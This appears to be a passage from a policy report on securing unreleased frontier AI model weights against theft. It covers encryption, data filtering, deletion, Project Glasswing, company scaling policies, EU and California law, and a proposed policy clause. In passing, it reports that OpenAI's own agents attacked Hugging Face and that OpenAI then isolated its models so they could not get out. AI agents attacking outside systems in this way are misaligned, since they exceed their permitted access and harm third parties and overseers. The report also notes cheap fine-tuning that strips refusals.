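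Encrypted hardware protects the weights only as well as the approved program does. If that program has a flaw, or an insider gets a malicious version approved, the chip will decrypt the weights for the attacker. Researchers have also found ways around earlier protected processors, some by tampering with the physical machine, so the machines still need guarding. Developers have to buy suitable chips and adapt their software to them months before training ends, and the software will probably run somewhat slower. At the end of training, the remaining decision is whether to confine the model to machines that already have the protection.

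Homomorphic encryption is a stronger form of encryption that lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Casper and colleagues put its practical limit at models with tens of millions of weights. A two-terabyte frontier model has about a trillion weights at two bytes each, so the method is not yet practical for a model that size.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

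A developer can also try to make the stolen file less harmful by running a classifier over the text before training and discarding documents on topics such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Thieves can easily stop a model from refusing requests, but they would have to add the missing knowledge themselves.

The most encouraging result comes from a 2025 filter by Kyle O'Brien and others, which used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. If training cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, that would be under $800,000. Their models knew much less about biological threats and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, far more than models with ordinary refusal training do. O'Brien is also an author of the Casper review, which praises this work but also describes its weaknesses. For instance, the filter removed many harmless documents, and the filtered model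 could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

That last weakness is serious if the weights are stolen, because the thief can connect the model to the web and nobody will be monitoring its searches. A model that was never trained on a subject might search badly, as people new to a subject do, but nobody seems to have tested this in large models.

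OpenAI's worst-case test suggests that filtering the training data did little to limit gpt-oss in biology. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works when it removes a whole field, but fails when it removes a narrow topic or tries to change how the model behaves. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Removing it would also remove the coding ability that the developer wants to sell.

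Data filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that expects its next model to be dangerous in biology should budget for it when it makes that forecast. If the filtering turns out not to have worked, the developer may need to train the model again from scratch. Filtering is more useful against a leak, where many people with modest skills get the weights, than against a state that can supply the missing data.

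### Training that resists tampering

After the main training, a developer can add further training meant to make the model hard to retrain. One approach repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. If this worked well, it would be ideal for a developer worried about theft, because the protection would be part of the weights and could be added to a nearly finished model.

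Defences against hostile training do not work well so far. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attacked the defences, the best resisted only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, since several hundred steps of 16 examples each would use several thousand examples. Casper and colleagues also estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but at the rental prices assumed earlier, a thief could use 80 chips for a day for under $6,000.

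Defences that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which would affect the developer's customers before any thief. A developer could reasonably add a defence that takes little effort, to slow down casual users of a leaked copy, but it should not lower its estimate of the harm that a state or a competent criminal group could do.

A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies their source, has better results. Brown and colleagues tested one as a way of tracing stolen models and found it effective and cheap. It does not limit what the thief can do, and it helps only if investigators recover a copy. But a developer that marks each copy differently could tell from a recovered file which site it was stolen from. The developer can add the marks in the first days after training.

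### Delaying the final stage of training

Current models usually learn first from a huge body of text and then through reinforcement learning, which has them practise tasks and reinforces the attempts that succeed. Much of a model's skill at long tasks, including hacking, comes from the second stage. A developer whose security is not ready, or that has no immediate use for the finished model, could postpone that stage.

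Waiting to finish the model shortens the exposure period by starting it later. In the four-month example used to work out expected harm, the expected harm from theft is about 1.2% of the harm of an open release. If the developer waits two months to finish the model and open models still catch up on the same date, the figure falls to about 0.6%. However, the unfinished model could be stolen during those two months. If it would do half the harm of the finished one, this adds back about 0.3 percentage points, for a total of 0.9%.

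How much the delay helps depends on who gets the weights. An attacker like the one in the gpt-oss study could finish some of the training itself, but most people who download leaked weights could not. The delay also postpones the developer's revenue, and until training is finished, the developer cannot fully test the model and defenders cannot use it to prepare. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 shows that a leading company will accept a short delay, but not that one would accept a delay of months.

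### Deleting the weights

Only deletion makes future theft of a model nearly impossible. If a developer trains an exploratory model, learns what it wanted to know within a month and then deletes the weights, expected harm in the same example falls from 1.2% to about 0.3% of the harm from an open release. Companies train many models they never intend to sell, so deletion is often reasonable.

Deleting a company's best model means giving up an asset that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer would keep the data, the code and the experience, and could train a similar model when its defences were better, but it would have to pay most of the cost again. It could also no longer study the model that a thief might already have. For these reasons deletion is usually a last resort, as it was in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

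Deleting the weights fails if anyone overlooks a copy. Copies accumulate in backups, in checkpoints, on cloud companies' machines and in compressed versions made for speed. If a developer has encrypted every copy with the same key, destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once, including any that a thief took without the key. Disks that ever held unencrypted weights still need to be destroyed, and Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include procedures for this.

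Two milder forms of deletion deserve more use. A developer can put one encrypted copy of the weights on a machine with no network connection, split the key between several people and delete the other copies. It can also delete the versions that testers have retrained to comply with any request. Nobody needs these versions once the tests are over, and they are the worst ones to have stolen because the thief would not have to remove the model's refusals.

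### Project Glasswing: a head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Instead it gave access to organisations that could use the model to repair software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 further organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The maintainers had fixed the flaw before the announcement.

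By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the limit on progress was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, not finding them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Defenders could therefore expect a head start of 6 to 12 months if nobody stole the weights.

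If someone had stolen the weights on 22 May, a little over six weeks after the launch, they would probably have found many of the same flaws as Anthropic by running the model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Anthropic had by then disclosed 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and that 97 had confirmed patches. About 94% of the disclosed flaws therefore had no confirmed patch.

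If the weights had been stolen in the autumn, open-source software, at least, would not have been much better defended. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings dated from after the start of September, but only 15 of the fixes did. Some findings were not worth fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, though one project may not be typical. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has some interest in the comparison, but the counts come from Anthropic's ledger.

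As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It therefore doesn't fully support headlines such as Poireault's (2026) *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly patches it, the ledger doesn't record the fix. These companies can also push fixes to their customers, so the head start may have done much more for the most widely used commercial software than for open-source projects with a few volunteers, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much more.

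Glasswing would therefore have helped after a theft only to the extent that users had already installed the fixes. Until users install a fix, publishing it can even guide attackers to the flaw. A developer planning a similar programme would probably do better to pay for people who can check reports and write patches than to search for another 10,000 flaws.

It would also have to guard the list of flaws. More than 30,000 of Anthropic's findings were not yet public in November. Someone who stole that list would have a large supply of possible attacks without needing the model, and the file is too small for a limit on outgoing data to protect it. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it published only cryptographic fingerprints of the unfixed flaws, which prove that it knew of them without revealing the details. Access to the model needs guarding as well. The contractors got into Mythos Preview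 in April, the same month that Anthropic restricted it to chosen defenders.

A programme like this is better started early, because a thief could get ahead in any week between the end of training and a defender's first use of the model. Anthropic and many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The approach suits cybersecurity because a software patch can reach millions of machines in days. Preparing for a biological weapon requires better detection, stockpiles and vaccines, and a few months would allow little progress on them.

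### The first days after training

Measures that protect the file come first because they do not depend on any test result.

1. On the day a usable set of weights exists, list every copy, including checkpoints, backups, compressed versions and anything on a cloud company's machines. Delete the copies that nobody needs.
2. On the same day, move the remaining copies to as few sites as possible and encrypt them. Cancel all standing access, including that of AI agents, and grant it again case by case with a second person's approval. Put a different watermark in each copy.
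3. Before staff begin using the model, set the limit on outgoing data, sized for a compressed file. Send a harmless file of that size and see how long it takes anyone to notice.
4. Within a few days, run a short capability test with the safeguards removed. If the model is barely stronger than one already stored on the same systems, give it the same protections, record the result and stop here.
5. If the result is worrying or unclear, tell a named government contact and bring in an outside reviewer. Do not wait for the full tests.
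6. Run the full tests at the protected sites. Afterwards delete any version that testers retrained to be more harmful.
7. While the tests run, write down what the company will do if it discovers a theft: who decides, whom to call, and what to tell other companies. In the rankings by Gekker and colleagues, plans for responding to incidents came third in cost-effectiveness.
8. If the model is dangerous in cybersecurity, give defenders access through the company's servers, starting with those who maintain the most widely used software. Pay for the checking and patching too.
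9. Have a named person compare the expected harm from theft with the company's limit and decide, on the record, whether to use the model, postpone further training, move the weights offline or delete them. Set a date for making the estimate again.

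## Writing the trigger into company policies and law

The steps above are voluntary until a company policy or a law requires them, and the wording of that policy or law determines when the duty begins. It may begin when a model reaches a certain level of ability, when staff start using it, when customers can buy access, or when the company concludes that the model is dangerous. These dates can be months apart, and a thief can take the weights at any time in between.

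### Anthropic's commitments from 2023 to 2026

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, this meant the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

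Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) extended the rule to storage. The company could "deploy or store" a model only if the model was well below the dangerous thresholds, or if stronger safeguards were in place and the model was well below the next set of thresholds. Including storage matters most for theft, because a model can be stolen even if nobody is using it. Anthropic gave itself about a month to finish full testing once a model became notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

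Anthropic had already learned that such deadlines can be too short. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months, and the company once finished three days late because it was improving the tests. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop if a future model needs stronger protections than the company has in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which cover the weights of stored models.

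Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with comparable models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections and delay until it has done so.

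Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A model could cross the CB-2 threshold for biological weapons without meeting that definition, and neither promise would have applied to Mythos 5 in June 2026. Since April the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not require it to pause.

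### Risk Reports and unreleased models

The main new duty since February is to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how the company protects them and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.4 sets out which models a report must cover.

| Model | Must a Risk Report cover it? | Must Anthropic publish a separate analysis between reports? |
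|---|---|---|
| On public release | Yes | Yes, if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed |
| In use by staff, with much greater risk of sabotage or of automating AI research than earlier models | Yes | Yes, within 30 days of the company concluding this |
| In use by staff, with greater danger only in biology or hacking | No | No |
| Finished, but not in use by anyone | No | No |

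A model can therefore be worth stealing for its biological or hacking skills and not be covered by the rules until its release. The main text of version 3.0 was broader, covering internal models that could pose "significant risks" beyond those of the public ones, without limiting these to sabotage and automated research. Anthropic may include other models voluntarily, so Model 2's inclusion in the August report does not show whether the rules required it.

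Even when the 30-day period applies, the analysis can come late, because the period starts only when Anthropic reaches a conclusion about the model. Suppose training ends on 1 January, staff begin using the model on 1 March, and Anthropic concludes on 1 April that the model's risks far exceed those of earlier models. The analysis is due on 1 May, four months after someone could first have stolen the weights. At the illustrative theft risk used earlier, expected harm would by then have reached 1.2% of the harm of an open release, above the example limit. The ASL-3 protections would have applied throughout, but nobody would have had to ask whether they were enough for this model.

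Anthropic's policy gives insiders some ways to notice a late or missing conclusion. At least 200 employees must receive each final report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. Outside experts have to review the substance of a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request such a review.

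### Can one developer bind itself?

In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected capability thresholds to be clear, but its models approached them without clearly passing them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the American government in particular had put competitiveness first. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest protections alone.

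These reasons reflect a collective-action problem, in which each company would be better off if all took precautions but loses out if it acts alone. This argument has some force for theft. Suppose two companies hold equally dangerous models, and in a given year thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the careful company's weights and a 10% chance of stealing the careless company's. They then have a 14.5% chance of getting at least one set. If the careful company never finishes its model, that chance falls only to 10%, and it may rise again if customers and researchers move to the careless company. The careful company would also lose its influence over industry standards.

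The argument is much weaker when one company is ahead. If only the careful company has such a model, stopping cuts the risk from 5% to zero. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead fits this reasoning, but it covers only models that automate research.

Critics doubt that what replaced the old promise will constrain anyone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes Risk Reports as often revealing and embarrassing for the companies, but thinks a company could easily game them if it wanted to. He also believes the American lead over China is larger than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumes, which would leave more room for delay. Others want legislation. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, published by Common Dreams, quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed outlawing AI "too powerful for humans to control".

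Anthropic's own record gives the critics some support. In its February announcement, the company credits the earlier policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards and describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. It is odd to drop a rule that worked at a reasonable cost, although Anthropic was worried about the next level of protection, not the one it had already reached. In November, the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, one purpose was to strengthen the protection of its weights. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Amodei called the delays costly.

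So a leading company can withstand a unilateral delay of six weeks. This is weak evidence about whether it could withstand a year's delay, and Anthropic was not acting entirely alone, since OpenAI had also slowed down by November. The collective-action argument is a good objection to an open-ended promise to stop, but a weak one to a duty to test a finished model and record a decision about it within a few weeks, because that duty would hardly help a rival.

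### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". A company following these rules can wait until release to add customer safeguards to a "High" model, even if the model spends a year in internal use. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

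OpenAI has moved several duties earlier since then. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that it cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

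By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review to enter the next stage, and that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. A finished model that stays in the research stage therefore faces no further review, but it sits in a cluster that OpenAI has cut off from the internet. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built this barrier to keep its models from getting out, and it should also make it harder to copy the weights over a network.

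The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests so that the company responds before a model reaches them. The company reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached one of these levels, and it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google made the collective-action argument before Anthropic did, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

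| Policy | What starts the duty | A finished model that nobody uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The company cannot show that a model is well below a threshold | Covered, because the rule applied to storage |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public release, or the company's conclusion about a model in internal use | Outside the Risk Reports, though general protection of weights continues |
| OpenAI, "High" | Deployment | Customer safeguards can wait |
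| OpenAI, "Critical" | Development | Covered |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Launch, or large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | The safety case can wait |

Only the two rules that mention storage or development clearly cover a model that is not in use. Anthropic has since replaced one of them. The other applies only at the highest level of danger, and OpenAI has used it once.

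### Astra and a duty that starts with doubt

OpenAI tightened its protection of Astra's weights and paused some internal work on 7 August 2026, when it suspected but had not confirmed that the model was "Critical" in cybersecurity. On a strict reading, the framework required safeguards during development only for a model that had reached that level. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September and began the release two days later, so the stronger protection was in place almost four weeks before any customer could use the model.

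The response was practical partly because it was limited. Work that met the controls could continue, so doubt about the model did not halt the whole project. A rule that stopped all work on every suspicious model would be far more disruptive and would put managers under pressure not to become suspicious.

OpenAI's doubt came from preliminary test results, so a company could easily avoid such doubt by not running tests. A duty that begins with uncertainty therefore needs a rule that a missing or unfinished test counts as uncertainty. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this by requiring the company to show that a model was well below the threshold.

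The doubt about Astra also went away fairly quickly, which may be unusual. Anthropic has been uncertain about its models' biological abilities for much longer. It supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. If nobody can ever rule out a danger, a trigger based on doubt goes off for every new model, so the company must be able to meet its requirements every time.

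Anthropic found a partial way round this for its threshold on models' ability to do research. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Comparing a new model with an older one is much easier than deciding whether it has crossed an absolute threshold.

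It is unclear how much credit the framework deserves for what happened with Astra. OpenAI said it strengthened its safeguards that month because of both the evidence about Astra and its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. After such a public security failure, it might have paused work even without a written rule. OpenAI was also rewriting the rule within eleven days of acting on it. The changes seem to have made the rules stricter, but a company that can rewrite a rule while a model is subject to it could also weaken the rule.

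### Legal duties to protect unreleased weights

The European Union imposes the clearest legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against attack. Under the Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, signatories must protect a model throughout its life, until they publish the weights for download or securely delete them. Releasing the model through an API or shelving it doesn't end the duty. The duty starts before the end of training, since the model's life includes its development.

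The Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This turns marginal harm into a rule that a developer can apply without estimating probabilities. The rule is rather blunt, because a small difference in capability decides whether a model gets the full duty or none. A model just behind the best open model is exempt even if it is better at the one skill a thief wants.

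The Code ties other duties to later dates. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office its full report on a model only by the time it places the model on the market. If someone steals the weights, the signatory must report the breach within five days. The rules are less clear for a model that never reaches the European market. The Act's duties apply to companies that place models on that market, although under one of its recitals the most capable models should always be subject to them. A company that trains a model in America only for its own researchers could argue that the Act does not apply.

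California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law lets each developer choose how strong the protection is and when it begins. A developer whose framework promised strong security only at release would be disclosing a poor policy, but might not be breaking the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company like Anthropic, whose market value was about $1.3 trillion at the end of November.

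SB 53 also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could give officials useful early information about unreleased models. But the law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovers that a foreign intelligence service has quietly copied its weights may not have to report the theft as one.

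Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi complains that the company has shown it will make one submission for the law and another "for real". The promises in the scaling policy may be stricter, but they are voluntary, and Anthropic can change them without changing its legal obligations to California. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks.

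*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes federal legislation that would include risk assessments, mandatory testing and evaluators working inside the companies. According to InfoCom, the assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and the law would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Common Dreams reports that the assessments would come before a company trains a model or deploys it internally, so the duty to assess risks would start before the weights existed.

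Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version, counted from the end of training. This is the only rule described here that starts at the end of training, but its purpose is to keep people in control of AI research. It restricts one use of the model and would not stop a thief from taking the weights on the first day. Still, it creates a recorded date and a two-week period in which a company could test for the harm a thief could do with the model.

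### A model clause

A company could adopt the following clause, or a legislature could adapt it.

1. *Event.* This clause applies from the day the company first holds a complete set of weights that its staff could use, whether or not it plans to release the model. It applies again whenever further training makes the model notably more capable.
2. *Test.* The company tests the model with its safeguards removed and compares it with the strongest model that anyone can download. It treats the model as dangerous until the results show otherwise. A missing or unfinished test shows nothing.
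3. *Deadline.* The company completes the test within 14 days. Until the responsible officer has decided, only testers may use the model, and the weights stay on the company's most secure systems.
4. *Responsible person.* Within seven more days, the named officer decides in writing whether the company may use the model and continue training it, or must move the weights offline or delete them. The officer states the expected harm from theft and the company's limit, and sends the decision to the board the same day. If the officer has not decided by then, the company moves the weights offline.
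5. *Exception.* The officer may skip the test if the model is no stronger than a tested model on the same systems. The board may extend the deadline once, by 14 days, or allow use above the limit because of what competitors are doing, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. No exception suspends the protection of the weights. Changes to this clause apply only to models that finish training after the change.

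The trigger has to be an event that an outsider could check afterwards. "When we determine that the model is dangerous" does not qualify, because the company controls the date. A better trigger is the first day staff could load and use the weights, which the company's systems record. To define "notably more capable", the company can use the fourfold and six-month thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

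The test accounts for companies that would rather not know whether a model is dangerous. It also uses the EU Code's comparison with downloadable models, but only as evidence for the officer, because an automatic exemption would ignore a model's unusual strength in one dangerous field. Calling a model dangerous does not oblige the company to stop work on it. If it did, the long uncertainty about biological risks would have stopped every leading developer.

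Fourteen days will often be too short for certainty. OpenAI needed 25 days to reach a firm conclusion on Astra. Under this clause the officer would have had to decide on day 21, with incomplete evidence, and assume the worst about the model. A longer deadline would allow better tests but leave the weights exposed for longer. In the earlier example, where publication has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophic attack, the chance of that attack through theft is about 1 in 47,000 over 21 days and 1 in 28,000 over 35 days, which includes the extension. Both are well within the example limit of 1 in 10,000.

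The clause names one officer because a committee can postpone a decision without anyone being to blame. That officer will probably be an employee whose colleagues are waiting to use the model, so only the board should be able to dismiss them. If the officer makes no decision, the weights are moved offline, which puts the burden on the people who want to use the model. A law would also require the officer to send the date and the decision to a government agency, perhaps with the summaries that SB 53 already requires, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell that training has ended.

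The exception for competitors is the one most likely to make the rule meaningless, but a company might abandon a clause without it in its first serious race. Anthropic's current policy sets a good example. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves. The clause takes the same approach and limits the exception to decisions about using the model. A rival's carelessness may be a reason to use a dangerous model sooner, but it is no reason to guard the weights less carefully. The last sentence of the clause bars a company from loosening the rule for a model it has already trained.

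## Setting the security level that would make the trigger unnecessary

The clause proposed above has no end date. A company that could reliably prevent weight theft would gain little from holding back each new model for three weeks to guard against it, so anyone who adopts the clause should also specify when the duty ends.

### The exit condition

The trigger can lapse for a model when the chance of theft over the exposure period, by every attacker who would cause grave harm with it, falls below a stated limit. Let $G$ be that group of attackers, $p_i$ the yearly chance of theft by each of them, $T$ the exposure period in years and $L$ the limit. The condition is

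$$1-\prod_{i \in G}(1-p_i)^T \le L$$

The left side is the chance that at least one attacker in the group steals the weights. Unlike the calculation of expected harm, it counts every theft as being as harmful as publication. That overstates the danger from a state that keeps the model to itself, but a rule for switching off a precaution should err toward overstating the danger.

The developer calculates $L$ from the risk it is willing to accept. In the earlier example, it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic attack, and publishing the weights has a 1% chance of leading to one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives an $L$ of 1%. The last three columns show the highest combined yearly chance of theft that meets the condition.

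| Chance that a theft leads to the attack | $L$ | Four months' exposure | Ten months' exposure | Two years' exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 27% | 12% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.12% | 0.05% |

A developer near SL3 may already meet the easiest of these targets. In the invented example with ten criminal attempts and two state attempts, the chance of theft in a year was 22%, below the 27% target. For a model in the middle row with a four-month lead, the same developer would have to cut that chance to about 3%, a seventh of its current level. It could not show from its record that it had succeeded. Even if every theft came to light, establishing at 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 3% would take about 100 developer-years without a theft. The developer would have to argue from the strength of its defences instead.

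The attackers in $G$ depend on what the model can do. If it mainly helps people with basic training make known weapons, $G$ includes anyone who might publish or sell the weights, such as criminals, ideological hackers and disgruntled employees. The developer can leave out a state that would keep the weights secret, because such a state already employs trained people. In this case the developer needs SL3. If the model can replace scarce weapons experts, states with weapons programmes also belong in $G$, and the developer needs SL4, or SL5 if a leading state wants the model badly enough.

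However, reaching a security level does not guarantee that the condition is met. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state institutions. If "most" means nine in ten, and one state tries once a year, the chance of theft is 10% a year. That would meet the condition only for a model in the top row, and for no more than a year.

The developer still has to run the short test without safeguards on every new model, because it needs the test to find out which attackers belong in the group. If it meets the condition, it can skip the waiting period and the officer's decision about theft for that model. The exemption does not carry over to a stronger successor, which may attract attackers whom the same defences cannot stop.

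### What the developers' frameworks demand

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published what security they match to particular model abilities. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic asks of the industry | What Anthropic promises for itself | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
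|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 protections or better | SL2+ | "High" controls |
| Replace scarce experts in making new weapons | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | No separate level | Halt development until it has set a standard |
| Greatly assist serious cyberattacks | No threshold | No threshold | SL2+ | "High" controls, or a halt at "Critical" |
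| Greatly speed up AI research | Roughly SL4, if progress doubles | Ambitious security research and wider internal monitoring | SL3 | "High" controls |
| Automate AI research | Roughly SL4 | The same research and monitoring | SL4 | Halt development until it has set a standard |

At its first biological and chemical threshold, Anthropic asks other developers to do less than it does itself. Its example of a precaution against opportunistic theft is central control over outside applications and software updates, which is closer to SL2 than to SL3. At the higher thresholds, it asks the industry for roughly SL4 but does not promise to reach SL4 itself. For models that automate research, it plans to finish "moonshot" projects that explore unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. This plan is sensible, but research projects do not protect existing weights.

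Anthropic's case for modest security at the first threshold depends on how it expects harm to happen. When it narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, it reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought people were more likely to get one through a jailbreak that works on every request than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee could give large numbers of people an unguarded model by posting the weights online, so the number of employees who could do this matters much less than whether one of them would. It took one recipient about a week to leak LLaMA's weights.

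Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar argument about biological weapons. The people who would gain most from the model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the model. The company therefore recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, dedicated insider-threat teams, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. The additions matter because RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. But the argument assumes that the thief and the user are the same person, which would be false if the weights were leaked or sold.

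Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model for cyberattacks. It still recommends SL2+ because it thinks automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. This looks optimistic, because six weeks after Project Glasswing began, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed still had no confirmed patch. A developer with a model like Astra could reasonably aim for SL4 during the first months, when defenders have patched the fewest flaws, and relax its security later.

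Google DeepMind also leaves itself room to do less, because it may judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer relied on that comparison, the standard would be whatever security the industry already had. There is also a gap in the timing, because a model that reaches a critical level must have adequate security before the company develops it further, but the only fixed deadline for the full capability assessment is the first external release.

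OpenAI lists the kinds of control that a "High" model needs, such as layered defences, strict limits on access and regular outside audits. The list refers to general information security standards such as ISO 27001, not to RAND's scale. For a "Critical" model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified suitable controls. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra in August 2026, but outsiders cannot easily tell which class of attacker they would stop. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dated back to 2023, and the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written.

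The three companies disagree most about research. If AI doubled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic would recommend SL4 and Google DeepMind would recommend SL3. Google DeepMind has a good reason for choosing the lower level, as it expects the speedup to come from models combined with the company's own workflows, so a thief with only the weights would gain less.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each level in RAND's benchmarks includes everything below it. Some of the main additions are these:

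| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | On dedicated devices under central management | In isolated storage, with hardware that caps how fast data can leave | On a network with no outside connection, apart from copies in production use |
| How staff reach them | Through software that makes copying hard, with approval from more than one person | Through specialised hardware, after a delay for review | Only under supervision |
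| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |
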